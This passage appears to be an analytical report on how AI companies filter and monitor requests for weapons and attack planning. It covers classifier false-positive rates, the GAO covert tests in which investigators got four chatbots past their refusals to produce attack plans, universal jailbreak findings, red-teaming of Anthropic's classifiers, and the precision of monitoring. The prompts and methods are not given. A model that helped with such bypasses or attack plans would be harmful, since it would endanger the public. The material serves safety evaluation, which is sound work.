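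Suppose a probe uses only three activations, though a real one uses many thousands. The activations are 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and b is −4. The total is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 4 = −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.38. If the activations at a later token are 3, 0 and 2, the total rises to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.82.

A single odd token could raise the total by chance, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, and only a sustained signal counts. When the filter is in use, they keep a running average instead, which has much the same effect but needs less memory.

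Cunningham and colleagues also had to train the probe with labels that apply to a whole exchange, not to each token. A safe answer and a dangerous one may both open with the same sentence about wearing gloves, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that sentence towards 0.5. They therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The harmless opening then has little influence, while a high score in a safe answer brings a heavy penalty. The penalty is heavy for good reason, because a single false alarm in use would cut off everything that followed.

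A probe needs very little computation by the standards of language models. For one medium-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe did have a weakness: it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the finished system it checks every exchange but blocks nothing by itself. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier trained from a small version of Claude examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

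z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a total before the sigmoid is applied, so positive numbers point towards harm and negative ones away from it. If the probe gives 1.5 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 0.825 − 1.35, or about −0.5, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining them works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the whole system adds only about 1 per cent to the computing required.

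### From 3,800 to 500 per million

Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges for the second check, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags, compared with 3,800 flags at the older rate of 0.38 per cent.

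Anthropic describes the change as an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the older filter covered only chemical weapons, while the newer system also covers other weapons. Cunningham and colleagues made a closer comparison by rebuilding the older design with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

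| Version | Subjects | Share of traffic refused or flagged | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | CBRN | about 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved version (Sharma and colleagues) | CBRN | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Chemical-weapons version (Sharma and colleagues) | Chemical only | 0.38% (increase) | 3,800 |
| Older design, rebuilt (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN | 0.073% | 730 |
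| Exchange classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-classifier cascade (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN | 0.036% | 360 |
| Finished system with probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN | 0.050% | 500 |

Compared with the rebuilt version, the drop is from 730 to 500, or about a third. The finished system flags slightly more than the cascade that came before it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only 3.5 per cent of the computing that the rebuilt older filter used. This matters for safety as well as profit, because a company can more easily afford to check all its traffic when the filter is cheap to run.

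The figure of 500 comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic but doesn't block any answers. In normal use, some people would rephrase a blocked question or send it again, which could change the rate.

Some of the 500 may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon rather than false positives, although Anthropic's summary treats the rate as one for harmless queries. A low rate also doesn't show that a filter catches dangerous requests, because a filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

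### Which subjects the filters cover

These numbers don't apply to a filter for guns, homemade bombs or attack plans. The rules for the chemical-weapons version permitted requests about making a bomb, building a gun and planning a school shooting. Sharma and colleagues wanted the classifier to learn one subject precisely, which left Claude's refusal training and other safeguards to handle those requests.

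Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to design or produce weapons or explosives, or to facilitate violence against people. But a company can enforce a ban in several ways, including training the model to refuse and closing accounts after a violation. The policy mentions real-time safeguards in "select domains", and its two examples of programmes for adjusting these safeguards concern cybersecurity and the life sciences.

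Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) shows the same emphasis in its recent model summaries. It describes automated filters on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 that block attempts to get help with known chemical or biological weapons. Claude Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict some biology research that could be useful or harmful. The Sonnet and Haiku summaries describe no equivalent filter for firearms, conventional explosives or attack planning. The summaries are selective, so such filters may exist, but outsiders can't assume from them that protection is equal.

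One reason is that the tests Anthropic runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy before releasing a model are for catastrophic risks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, lists the areas that Anthropic assessed under that policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the model's developers didn't intend. A mass shooting is below the scale of harm that the policy was written for.

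OpenAI's best-documented filter also focuses on biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-step system in which a fast classifier identifies conversations about biology and a second classifier, which uses more computing power, examines them. OpenAI separately offers outside developers a moderation classifier with a category for violent wrongdoing, which includes advice on getting weapons. OpenAI can therefore score such text, but each developer decides what to do with the score, and the category doesn't show how ChatGPT handles the same text.

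The limits OpenAI announced in October 2026 extend its protection to more ordinary weapons. According to Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026), OpenAI already limited the help ChatGPT gives teenagers in getting weapons, and the new rule also restricts practical information that the old one didn't cover. The report doesn't specify whether a separate filter or the model's own training will enforce the rule. This matters because a separate filter can still catch an answer after refusal training has failed.

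Google lets developers who use its Gemini models adjust filters for several kinds of content, including a broad "dangerous content" category. Answers about bombs or shootings could fall into that category, but a developer can't tell from its name how many dangerous answers the filter misses. In its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI listed filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company may have since added filters for other subjects to its newer models.

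In GAO's covert tests, all four companies' chatbots gave information that could help with a conventional attack. If filters for those subjects were running, they let at least some useful answers through. The tests can't show whether the companies had no such filters, set their thresholds too high or judged the answers harmless.

### Why guns and violence are harder to filter

The technique isn't limited to rare weapons. Sharma and colleagues mention an earlier study, which some of them had worked on, of classifiers for bomb-making alone. A company could already write rules about firearms or attack planning and generate examples from them, but the resulting filter might too often interrupt people who meant no harm.

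Few people discuss nerve agents with a chatbot, and fewer still have a good reason to ask how to make one. But people often discuss guns and violence when they ask about the news, films, video games, wars, hunting or self-defence, and a woman whose husband has threatened her may need to describe the threat in detail. OpenAI notes that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts as well as potentially dangerous ones.

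The older filter blocked an extra 3.4 per cent of conversations about chemistry. As a rough illustration, suppose a weapons filter wrongly blocks the same share of conversations on its subject. If that subject comes up once in every 1,000 conversations, the filter produces 34 false positives per million conversations. If it comes up once in every 20, an equally accurate filter produces 1,700, or 50 times as many, because the subject is more common. Both frequencies are invented for the example.

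Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Using broadly the same methods, Sharma and colleagues recorded a refusal rate of 1.74 per cent for CBRN weapons and an increase of only 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons. The rules also differed in other ways, so wider coverage may not explain the whole gap. There seems to be a similar effect in cybersecurity. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi reports that the model's cybersecurity classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often than those on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, partly because they now permit some work that Fable 5's classifiers stopped.

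Rules about firearms are also harder to write than rules about chemical weapons. A rule about chemical weapons can refer to a treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, and almost nobody needs instructions for making the worst of them. No comparable list separates innocent questions about firearms from dangerous ones. Cleaning a rifle, choosing ammunition and storing both safely are normal parts of hunting, and what is legal in one country may be a crime in another.

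For specialised subjects, a company can make exceptions for people who prove that they need the information. Anthropic, for example, lets users apply for adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. This is practical for laboratories, but checking every hunter, crime novelist and worried parent who asks about a gun would be far less practical, and many of them would object to proving their identity to ask an ordinary question.

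OpenAI's rule for teenagers avoids part of the problem by applying a strict limit to a smaller group whatever their intent, so the system doesn't have to infer it. For adults, OpenAI would have to block far more questions or rely on some evidence of intent.

A company might still decide to accept more false positives in order to block help with conventional attacks. These attacks usually kill fewer people than a successful chemical or biological attack could, but many more people attempt them.

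Attack planning is the hardest of these subjects to filter because it may have no distinctive vocabulary. A threshold low enough to block an attacker's question about a building's opening hours would also block the same question from tourists.

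## How often people get past the filters

GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Each chatbot refused some requests, but in less than 12 hours each also gave the investigators information they judged good enough to plan an attack.

Saying that the filters failed can mean four different things. A chatbot may answer a plain request that makes no attempt to hide its purpose. A jailbreak may work once, on one question. A universal jailbreak may work across a whole subject. Or testers may have measured how long a jailbreak takes to find, which could be ten minutes or several months.

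Each of these failures lets different people through. A chatbot that answers plain requests will help someone who types a question in a moment of anger. A jailbreak that works once helps a person who keeps trying, though he may have to start again with his next question. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, people with no skill can copy it until the company fixes the weakness. The time it takes to find a jailbreak matters because some people will give up first, as in the risk estimate by Clymer and colleagues.

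### How the GAO test worked

Senator Maggie Hassan asked for the investigation, which ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The investigators chose the four chatbots using surveys and web traffic figures. They didn't tell the companies, and Meyer reports in USA Today's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026) that the investigators posed as ordinary users.

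GAO investigators tested two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario in April and ran the experiment once with each chatbot. GAO withheld the prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan, to avoid helping anyone repeat the tests.

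Scripps News reports in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that both chatbots in the bombing scenario at first declined to comply, and that one of the two in the grid scenario at first refused to help with obtaining materials. All three later gave the investigators what they had asked for. Because of the initial refusals, the test did not show that these chatbots freely answer plain requests for help with a bombing.

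It is less clear how much skill this took. The investigators used what GAO calls common techniques for bypassing safeguards, and GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Kevin Walsh, who presented the results, directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity. People in that line of work probably know more about computers than the average user, but they don't specialize in breaking AI models.

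All four plans included a method and a location, and three suggested when to attack. The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

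The plans also had mistakes. IBTimes UK mentions inaccurate maps, an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event, and physical barriers that a chatbot had overlooked. For safety, the investigators changed some of their checks and left some instructions untested. They judged whether the information would help someone plan an attack, which is a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed.

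### How much four tests can establish

One success per chatbot is weak evidence about any single company. An investigator could have succeeded by luck even if the chatbot would help only one determined tester in twenty. The four successes in four attempts are more informative when taken together. If all four chatbots had the same chance of helping a tester like this, and that chance were below about 47 per cent, four successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). This suggests that a persistent and fairly capable person had a roughly even chance or better of getting this kind of help in spring 2026.

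MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms, so they shouldn't be used to rank the companies. A chatbot that helped with the grid scenario might have refused in the bombing scenario, or vice versa.

The investigators also claimed that the chatbots completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. According to their report, quoted by CBS News, many of the details were already on the internet, but the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up. The investigators measured the 12 hours but estimated the weeks or months, since no second team tried to write the same plans without a chatbot.

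### A high rate of refusal and a finished plan

Investigators sent more than 300 prompts to one company's chatbot. According to Walsh, the company's representatives said that a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. FedScoop reports that Walsh thought the company was almost showing off its safeguards, but the investigators still got the information they wanted.

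OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from ChatGPT and said that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, about 99 per cent of the responses complied.

A person planning an attack doesn't need most of his requests to succeed, though, because he can discard 322 disappointing answers and keep three. Some of the 322 may have helped him too, since an answer about a public event or a road map can fill a gap in a plan without breaking any rule. OpenAI's question about which details came from ChatGPT matters more for dividing the blame than for public safety, because a real attacker would also combine the chatbot's answers with whatever else he knew.

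OpenAI counted responses, while the investigators counted plans, so a filter that judges one exchange at a time can do very well by OpenAI's measure and still fail by the investigators' measure.

### The reply that the models were old

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the findings concerning but said the testing was done months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT. Google also pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology, including the model's ability to refuse criminal requests when users hide their intent.

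As the companies say, the tests were about seven months old when the results came out on 18 November, and OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 models. The result is therefore not a reliable measure of what ChatGPT would do today.

OpenAI also offered some evidence of improvement by sending the investigators' old requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that the new model refused the prompts behind all three responses that OpenAI considered failures.

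This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because OpenAI did the checking itself. The investigators also chose each request based on the old model's previous answer, and tried something else when it refused. Replaying the same requests to a new model doesn't test whether they could get past its refusals by adjusting in the same way. A proper retest would give the investigators another 12 hours with the new model and let them change their approach.

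Anthropic said it assumes that someone can defeat any single safeguard, so it adds layers. It also asked for more detail to reproduce the results, which suggests that a covert test is harder to learn from than ordinary red-teaming. ABC News reports that the investigators shared their findings with the companies on request.

SpaceXAI said that it moderates different types of account differently, so the results for Grok may not apply to every user. The same may be true of other chatbots.

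### Whether any company noticed

The investigators' activity should also have been unusually easy for the companies' monitoring to detect. On each service, the investigators used one account to seek help over several hours with a plan for mass murder or an attack on the power supply, and the chatbot repeatedly refused. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

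Scripps News places both removals in the grid scenario, so the suspended account was probably on one of the chatbots in the bombing scenario. In every case the investigators had already received the information, and someone who has read a plan can still remember it or have notes on it after it is deleted from the chat history.

At best, monitoring detected three of the four, and it interrupted none of them in time. A late suspension can still help if a reviewer also contacts the police, because a real attacker would need days or weeks to prepare after finishing his plan. GAO's summary lists refusals, removed information and suspended accounts among the safeguards that its prompts triggered, but it mentions no report to the police. A company might have chosen not to contact the police because its reviewers recognised a test, though nothing in the companies' published replies suggests that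 they did.

### One jailbreak used many times

The GAO investigators worked on one plan at a time and adapted as they went. In an investigation published in October 2025, NBC News instead used a known jailbreak with many dangerous questions on several of OpenAI's models to see how often it worked.

It worked in 243 of 250 attempts (97 per cent) on two open-weight models, which run without the company's filters. GPT-5, then the leading model in ChatGPT, refused every time.

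The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 resists jailbreaks in general. The reporters had found a nearly universal jailbreak for the open-weight models, while for GPT-5 they had found only that one particular jailbreak didn't work. OpenAI may already have known about that jailbreak and trained the model to resist it. A patient tester with a different method could have done better, as the investigators did with ChatGPT in spring 2026.

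Both results are out of date for the commercial models, but they still hold for the two open-weight models because the files people downloaded in 2025 haven't changed.

Academic researchers have also published many attacks with high success rates, but they often test a model alone, without the filters, monitoring and bans that a commercial service adds.

### Universal jailbreaks in every system

Britain's AI Security Institute has looked for universal jailbreaks more systematically than a newsroom can. Its testers are specialists who work with the companies and can often try a model before its release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

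The institute also found evidence that safeguards can slow people down. When it compared two models released six months apart, its experts took about 40 times as long to break the later model's safeguards against biological misuse, with the time rising from minutes to several hours.

Both findings can be true because one is about whether a weakness exists and the other is about how hard it is to find. A determined specialist got past the filters on both models. Someone with only half an hour would often have succeeded against the earlier model but probably failed against the later one.

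Ten hours is still a short delay for an expert. In the earlier example of a weapons project, the safeguards had to add 30 days to deter a person who had only a month. A novice might need far longer than the expert to find the same weakness, or no time at all if somebody gives him the method. The institute's times are therefore a poor guide to how long a particular attacker would take, but they are good for comparing safeguards, as long as similar experts test them.

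The comparison also involves just two models. It shows that a company can make a jailbreak much harder to find within half a year, but not that the whole industry improves at that pace.

The improvement was also uneven. The institute found far weaker protection in other subjects than in biology. This fits the companies' published filters, which focus on biological and chemical weapons, and may help explain why the GAO investigators, who asked about a bombing and the power grid, needed less than 12 hours on each chatbot.

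### Red-teaming Anthropic's classifiers

The longest published tests of a filter are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic organised the tests and paid for successful attacks, so it had an interest in a good result, but it also published the filter's failures.

Sharma and colleagues first invited red-teamers to attack the early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list. After an estimated 3,000 hours of work, nobody had found one. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

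They also ran an automated test of a more usable version of the classifiers, using 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, a reduction of about 95 per cent. However, a model had generated these attempts in advance, whereas a human attacker would learn from each refusal.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a filter, with eight levels that each had a question about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in total, which was far more work than the institute's experts had needed for the models in their comparison.

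Cunningham and colleagues then tested their finished system. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one weakness that the researchers classed as high-risk, but no full universal jailbreak.

| Version | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | about 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration (Anthropic) | about 3,700 hours | four people passed all levels, at least one with a universal jailbreak |
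| Finished system with probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | over 1,700 hours | one high-risk weakness, no full universal jailbreak |

One weakness in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand. This is the right figure to quote for the finished system, but a rate based on a single event is uncertain. If weaknesses turned up at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 36,000 attempts to one in 8 million.

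Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, but this result is similarly uncertain. If such discoveries came at random and at a steady rate, going that long without one would be fairly unlikely if they took less than about 570 hours on average. The result is therefore consistent with an average of 570 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work, and also with an average many times longer, but it isn't evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

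According to a footnote in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, outside experts beat an intermediate version of the system. People with fresh ideas may find in a few days a way past a filter that its regular testers missed in months, and more hours from the same testers can't rule that out.

Even with these doubts, the results differ widely between subjects. Anthropic's filter held for more than 1,700 hours in a subject the company had spent years learning to protect. But its chatbot, Claude, was one of the four that gave the GAO investigators a plan for a conventional attack within 12 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a universal jailbreak is harder to find than enough answers for one plan. Still, a reader who knew only the first result would have too much confidence in Claude's safeguards against planning conventional attacks.

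### What a thousand attempts can do

In all of these tests, the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of safety unless it is clear how many attempts a person can make.

Imagine a filter so good that each attempt to get past it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If a person makes 1,000 attempts, and each one has the same chance whatever happened before, the probability that at least one succeeds is

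1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times to get past a filter that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At the 4.4 per cent success rate from the automated test of Anthropic's classifiers, they would have a better than even chance after 16 attempts.

Companies don't have to allow 1,000 attempts. Each blocked request is also a warning, and a service can close the account. Let every failed attempt carry a 5 per cent chance of an immediate ban. An attempt can then end in three ways: it succeeds (0.1 per cent), it fails and the company closes the account (just under 5 per cent), or it fails and the person can try again (about 95 per cent). Trying again puts him back where he was, so his chance of succeeding before a ban depends only on the first two numbers:

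0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

A rule that misses 19 out of 20 failed attempts still cuts an account's chance of getting past the filter from 63 per cent to about 2 per cent. Under this rule an account lasts about 20 attempts on average, and each attempt has only a one in a thousand chance of success.

The rule works this well only because the filter is already strong. If each attempt had a 4.4 per cent chance of success, the person would have a 48 per cent chance of getting past the filter before his first ban under the same rule.

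Opening new accounts undoes much of the benefit of a ban. With ten accounts, his chance of success rises from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. With 35 it reaches a half, and with 50 it is back at 63 per cent, because 50 accounts with about 20 attempts each give him 1,000 attempts. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before the ban, but to keep trying he has to open another account, which may take time or money or risk exposing him. If the company can recognise him when he returns and limit him to three accounts, his chance stays below 6 per cent.

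His chances also depend on what he needs from the chatbot. If he must find a new jailbreak for each of three questions, on one account, his chance of getting all three answered is about 0.02³, or less than one in 100,000. A universal jailbreak would work for all three, so he would only have to find one. This is why companies pay the largest rewards for universal jailbreaks, and why a report that "a jailbreak" worked is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind it was.

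The figures of 0.1 and 5 per cent are invented, and treating the attempts as independent can make the estimates too high or too low. A person who sends the same blocked request 1,000 times will mostly get the same refusal, so his chance of success may be far below 63 per cent. A person who learns from each refusal gets better with practice, so his chance may be higher than the estimate. The GAO investigators seem closer to the second case, since they got past every chatbot's refusals within hours.

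The calculation also assumes that the ban comes at once. In the GAO test, the one suspension came after the work was finished. If a company takes a day to review a flagged account and the user can make 300 attempts in that day, a filter that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts still leaves a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A faster ban would reduce that chance, but the company would have less time to check whether the user was an attacker or someone harmless, such as a novelist doing research.

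## How monitoring looks for users who plan violence, and how often it errs

An expert can usually tell whether a filter classified a piece of text correctly by reading the text. Monitoring is harder to check because the company is trying to judge whether a person will attack someone, which hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

If the dismissed employee types that he could kill his old boss, a reviewer has to work out whether he means it, because there is no dangerous answer for a filter to block.

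Mistakes in monitoring also do more harm than mistakes in filtering. A novelist loses one answer when a filter wrongly blocks her question, but if reviewers wrongly judge her to be dangerous, a stranger has read her chats, she may lose her account, and in the worst case the police come to her home.

One message rarely reveals much about a person, so companies look at what an account does over time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI was describing scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, in which a group repeats its methods many times, whereas someone planning a first attack has no earlier attacks to compare it with.

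### From an automated signal to an investigation

OpenAI describes three stages of monitoring. In the first, software scans users' messages and behavior using classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before reaching a verdict), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Blocklists and hash-matching catch only what someone has already catalogued, so detecting a new message about violence depends mostly on the classifiers and reasoning models. A case can also begin with a complaint from a user or an outsider, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

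In the second stage, trained staff read the flagged material in context. They have limited access to user information and work inside secure systems. They decide whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether they can drop it or give it low priority. In *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*, Al-Sibai quotes an August 2025 OpenAI post calling these reviewers "a small team".

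In the third stage, investigators assess the overall risk in a limited number of cases that show signs of serious harm. They use structured criteria, asking the same questions about every case instead of relying on a general impression. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI's statement doesn't list the criteria or give figures for how many cases reach each stage or how long each stage takes.

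ChatGPT can also draw on safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In the company's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, its updates improved safe responses by 52 per cent when signs of harm to others were spread across several conversations, and by 16 per cent within one long conversation.

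These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the baseline rates. The tests also measured how well ChatGPT replied in simulated conversations, not whether a reviewer would have been alerted to the user. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats a harmless person in later conversations.

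Anthropic's 2025 account of its safeguards describes its software in more detail than how a reviewer would decide that someone is a danger to others. Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini describes automated checks followed by manual review, for which Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, describes a system based on how often a customer's content is flagged and how severe it is. None of these documents gives an error rate for finding people who plan violence.

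### Why most flags are wrong when attackers are rare

Three numbers describe how well a monitoring system works. Sensitivity is the share of people planning an attack whom the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags. The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, depends on both of these and on the base rate:

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

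Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack. If a monitoring system flagged 99 per cent of the planners and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, its accuracy would be extraordinary; these two rates are invented for illustration. It would correctly flag 1,188 planners and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other users, so about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

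If human reviewers then keep 90 per cent of the correct flags and clear 99 per cent of the wrong ones, about 1,069 planners and 12,000 harmless people remain, so about 8 per cent of the remaining cases are right. That is a huge improvement, but a company that acted on every case would still act against about eleven harmless people for each planner. It would also miss 131 planners, 12 because the software never flagged them and 119 because a reviewer cleared them.

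Catching more planners would barely change this, since finding the 12 the software misses would add only 12 correct flags. Reducing false positives would help far more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless users instead of 0.1 per cent, about 47 per cent of the cases left after review would be correct.

### How far the example can be trusted

Nobody knows the true base rate. OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't supply it, since Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline to measure the number by. The result changes a great deal with the assumption, even if the accuracy of the software and the reviewers stays the same:

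| Share of users planning an attack | Planners per week | Flags that are right | Right after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | about 1% | about 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | about 0.1% | about 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | about 0.01% | about 0.9% |

Suicide risk is much more common than planning violence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the same invented accuracy, about 60 per cent of flags for suicide risk would be correct before human review.

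The example also covers only one week. If 1.2 million different harmless people were flagged every week, the total would pass 60 million in a year. The total would be far smaller if the flags fell mostly on the same crime writers and gamers, and the company could learn to recognise them. But reviewers who have repeatedly cleared someone may check that person's next flag less carefully.

Whether a flag is wrong depends on how the danger is defined. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels real conversations using a definition that covers explicit threats, plans or wishes to commit physical violence, now or in the future. The definition excludes fiction, role play, metaphor and past intentions, but it includes routine violence that some cultures accept, such as spanking a child, even though this is unrelated to planning an attack.

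A small change in how a threat is defined can change the number of flags severalfold. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes software that searched dialogue in video clips for threats. Under a definition that included giving orders, the software marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in films. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, it marked 129.

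But a narrow definition may exclude someone dangerous. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school with ChatGPT. He had uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. A rule that excludes role play would exclude his case, even though the details came from his own life. OpenAI decided not to contact the police, and its employees know of no violence by him since.

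This case also makes a reviewer's accuracy hard to define. Mint reports that staff from several departments met to discuss about ten cases and disagreed about which ones to report. The illustration has reviewers keep 90 per cent of the planners, which assumes that someone can check who was planning violence. In the Texas case, that may never be possible. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that even people who study violence often disagree about what counts as violent content.

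Reviewers also do worse when real cases are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Reading chats is a different task, but a reviewer who expects one real case in 1,000 flags has even more reason to assume that any given flag is a false alarm.

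The assumption of 99 per cent sensitivity is probably the least realistic, since some people who plan attacks won't tell a chatbot anything revealing. If 40 per cent of them ask only ordinary questions or don't mention the subject, the system can't flag more than 60 per cent without also flagging other users who behave the same way. The example would then produce about 713 correct flags instead of 1,188, and about 5 per cent of the flags left after review would be correct.

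Other users reveal a lot, but gradually, over many messages. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) examined the records of the man charged with a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who has pleaded not guilty. He sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the year before the attack. Dozens of conversations showed that he was lonely, aggrieved, suicidal or focused on extremist violence. A system that scored each message separately would have had to notice the messages in these conversations among thousands of others, most only a sentence or two long.

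### Counting the people a system misses

A company can estimate its false positives by rereading a sample of its flags, but any planners it missed are among all the users it didn't flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, shows how researchers can search for missed cases. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without knowing how the software had classified them, and looked for signs of suicide risk or self-injury that it had missed.

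If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of n conversations, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of missed cases is below 3/n. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5 per cent. This limit is informative about suicide risk but almost useless for violence on the scale of the earlier example, because 0.5 per cent of 1.2 billion users is six million people. A random sample would need about three million users to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person planning violence.

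A company is likely to learn about many of the violent plans its monitoring missed from news of attacks. It can also write simulated conversations and count how many its system flags, but people planning real violence may not write the way the company expects.

Outside testers can also find some failures. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The alerts often came late or not at all after conversations on teenagers' accounts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These are all more common than planning an attack, so OpenAI has had more examples of them to learn from.

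### What tests of language models have measured

The closest recent tests are of related tasks, and their error rates are far higher than those in the example. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested how well 20 language models judged conversations between people and AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. The best model wrongly labelled 3 per cent of the 465 safe conversations as harmful, and the worst wrongly labelled 90 per cent.

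In one safe conversation, the user role-played a scene in which a man dragged her away. Several of the words could come from a real report of violence, so a model might wrongly flag it. The models performed worst on implied intent and on categories such as manipulation and physical or verbal aggression, where many of their flags were wrong.

The models also missed harmful conversations. For 16 of the 20, precision on the "no harm" label was below 80 per cent, which on the usual definition means that more than one in five of the conversations they labelled safe were harmful. *AICompanionBench* treats this result as a sign of false positives, but the false-positive rates are better evidence of those.

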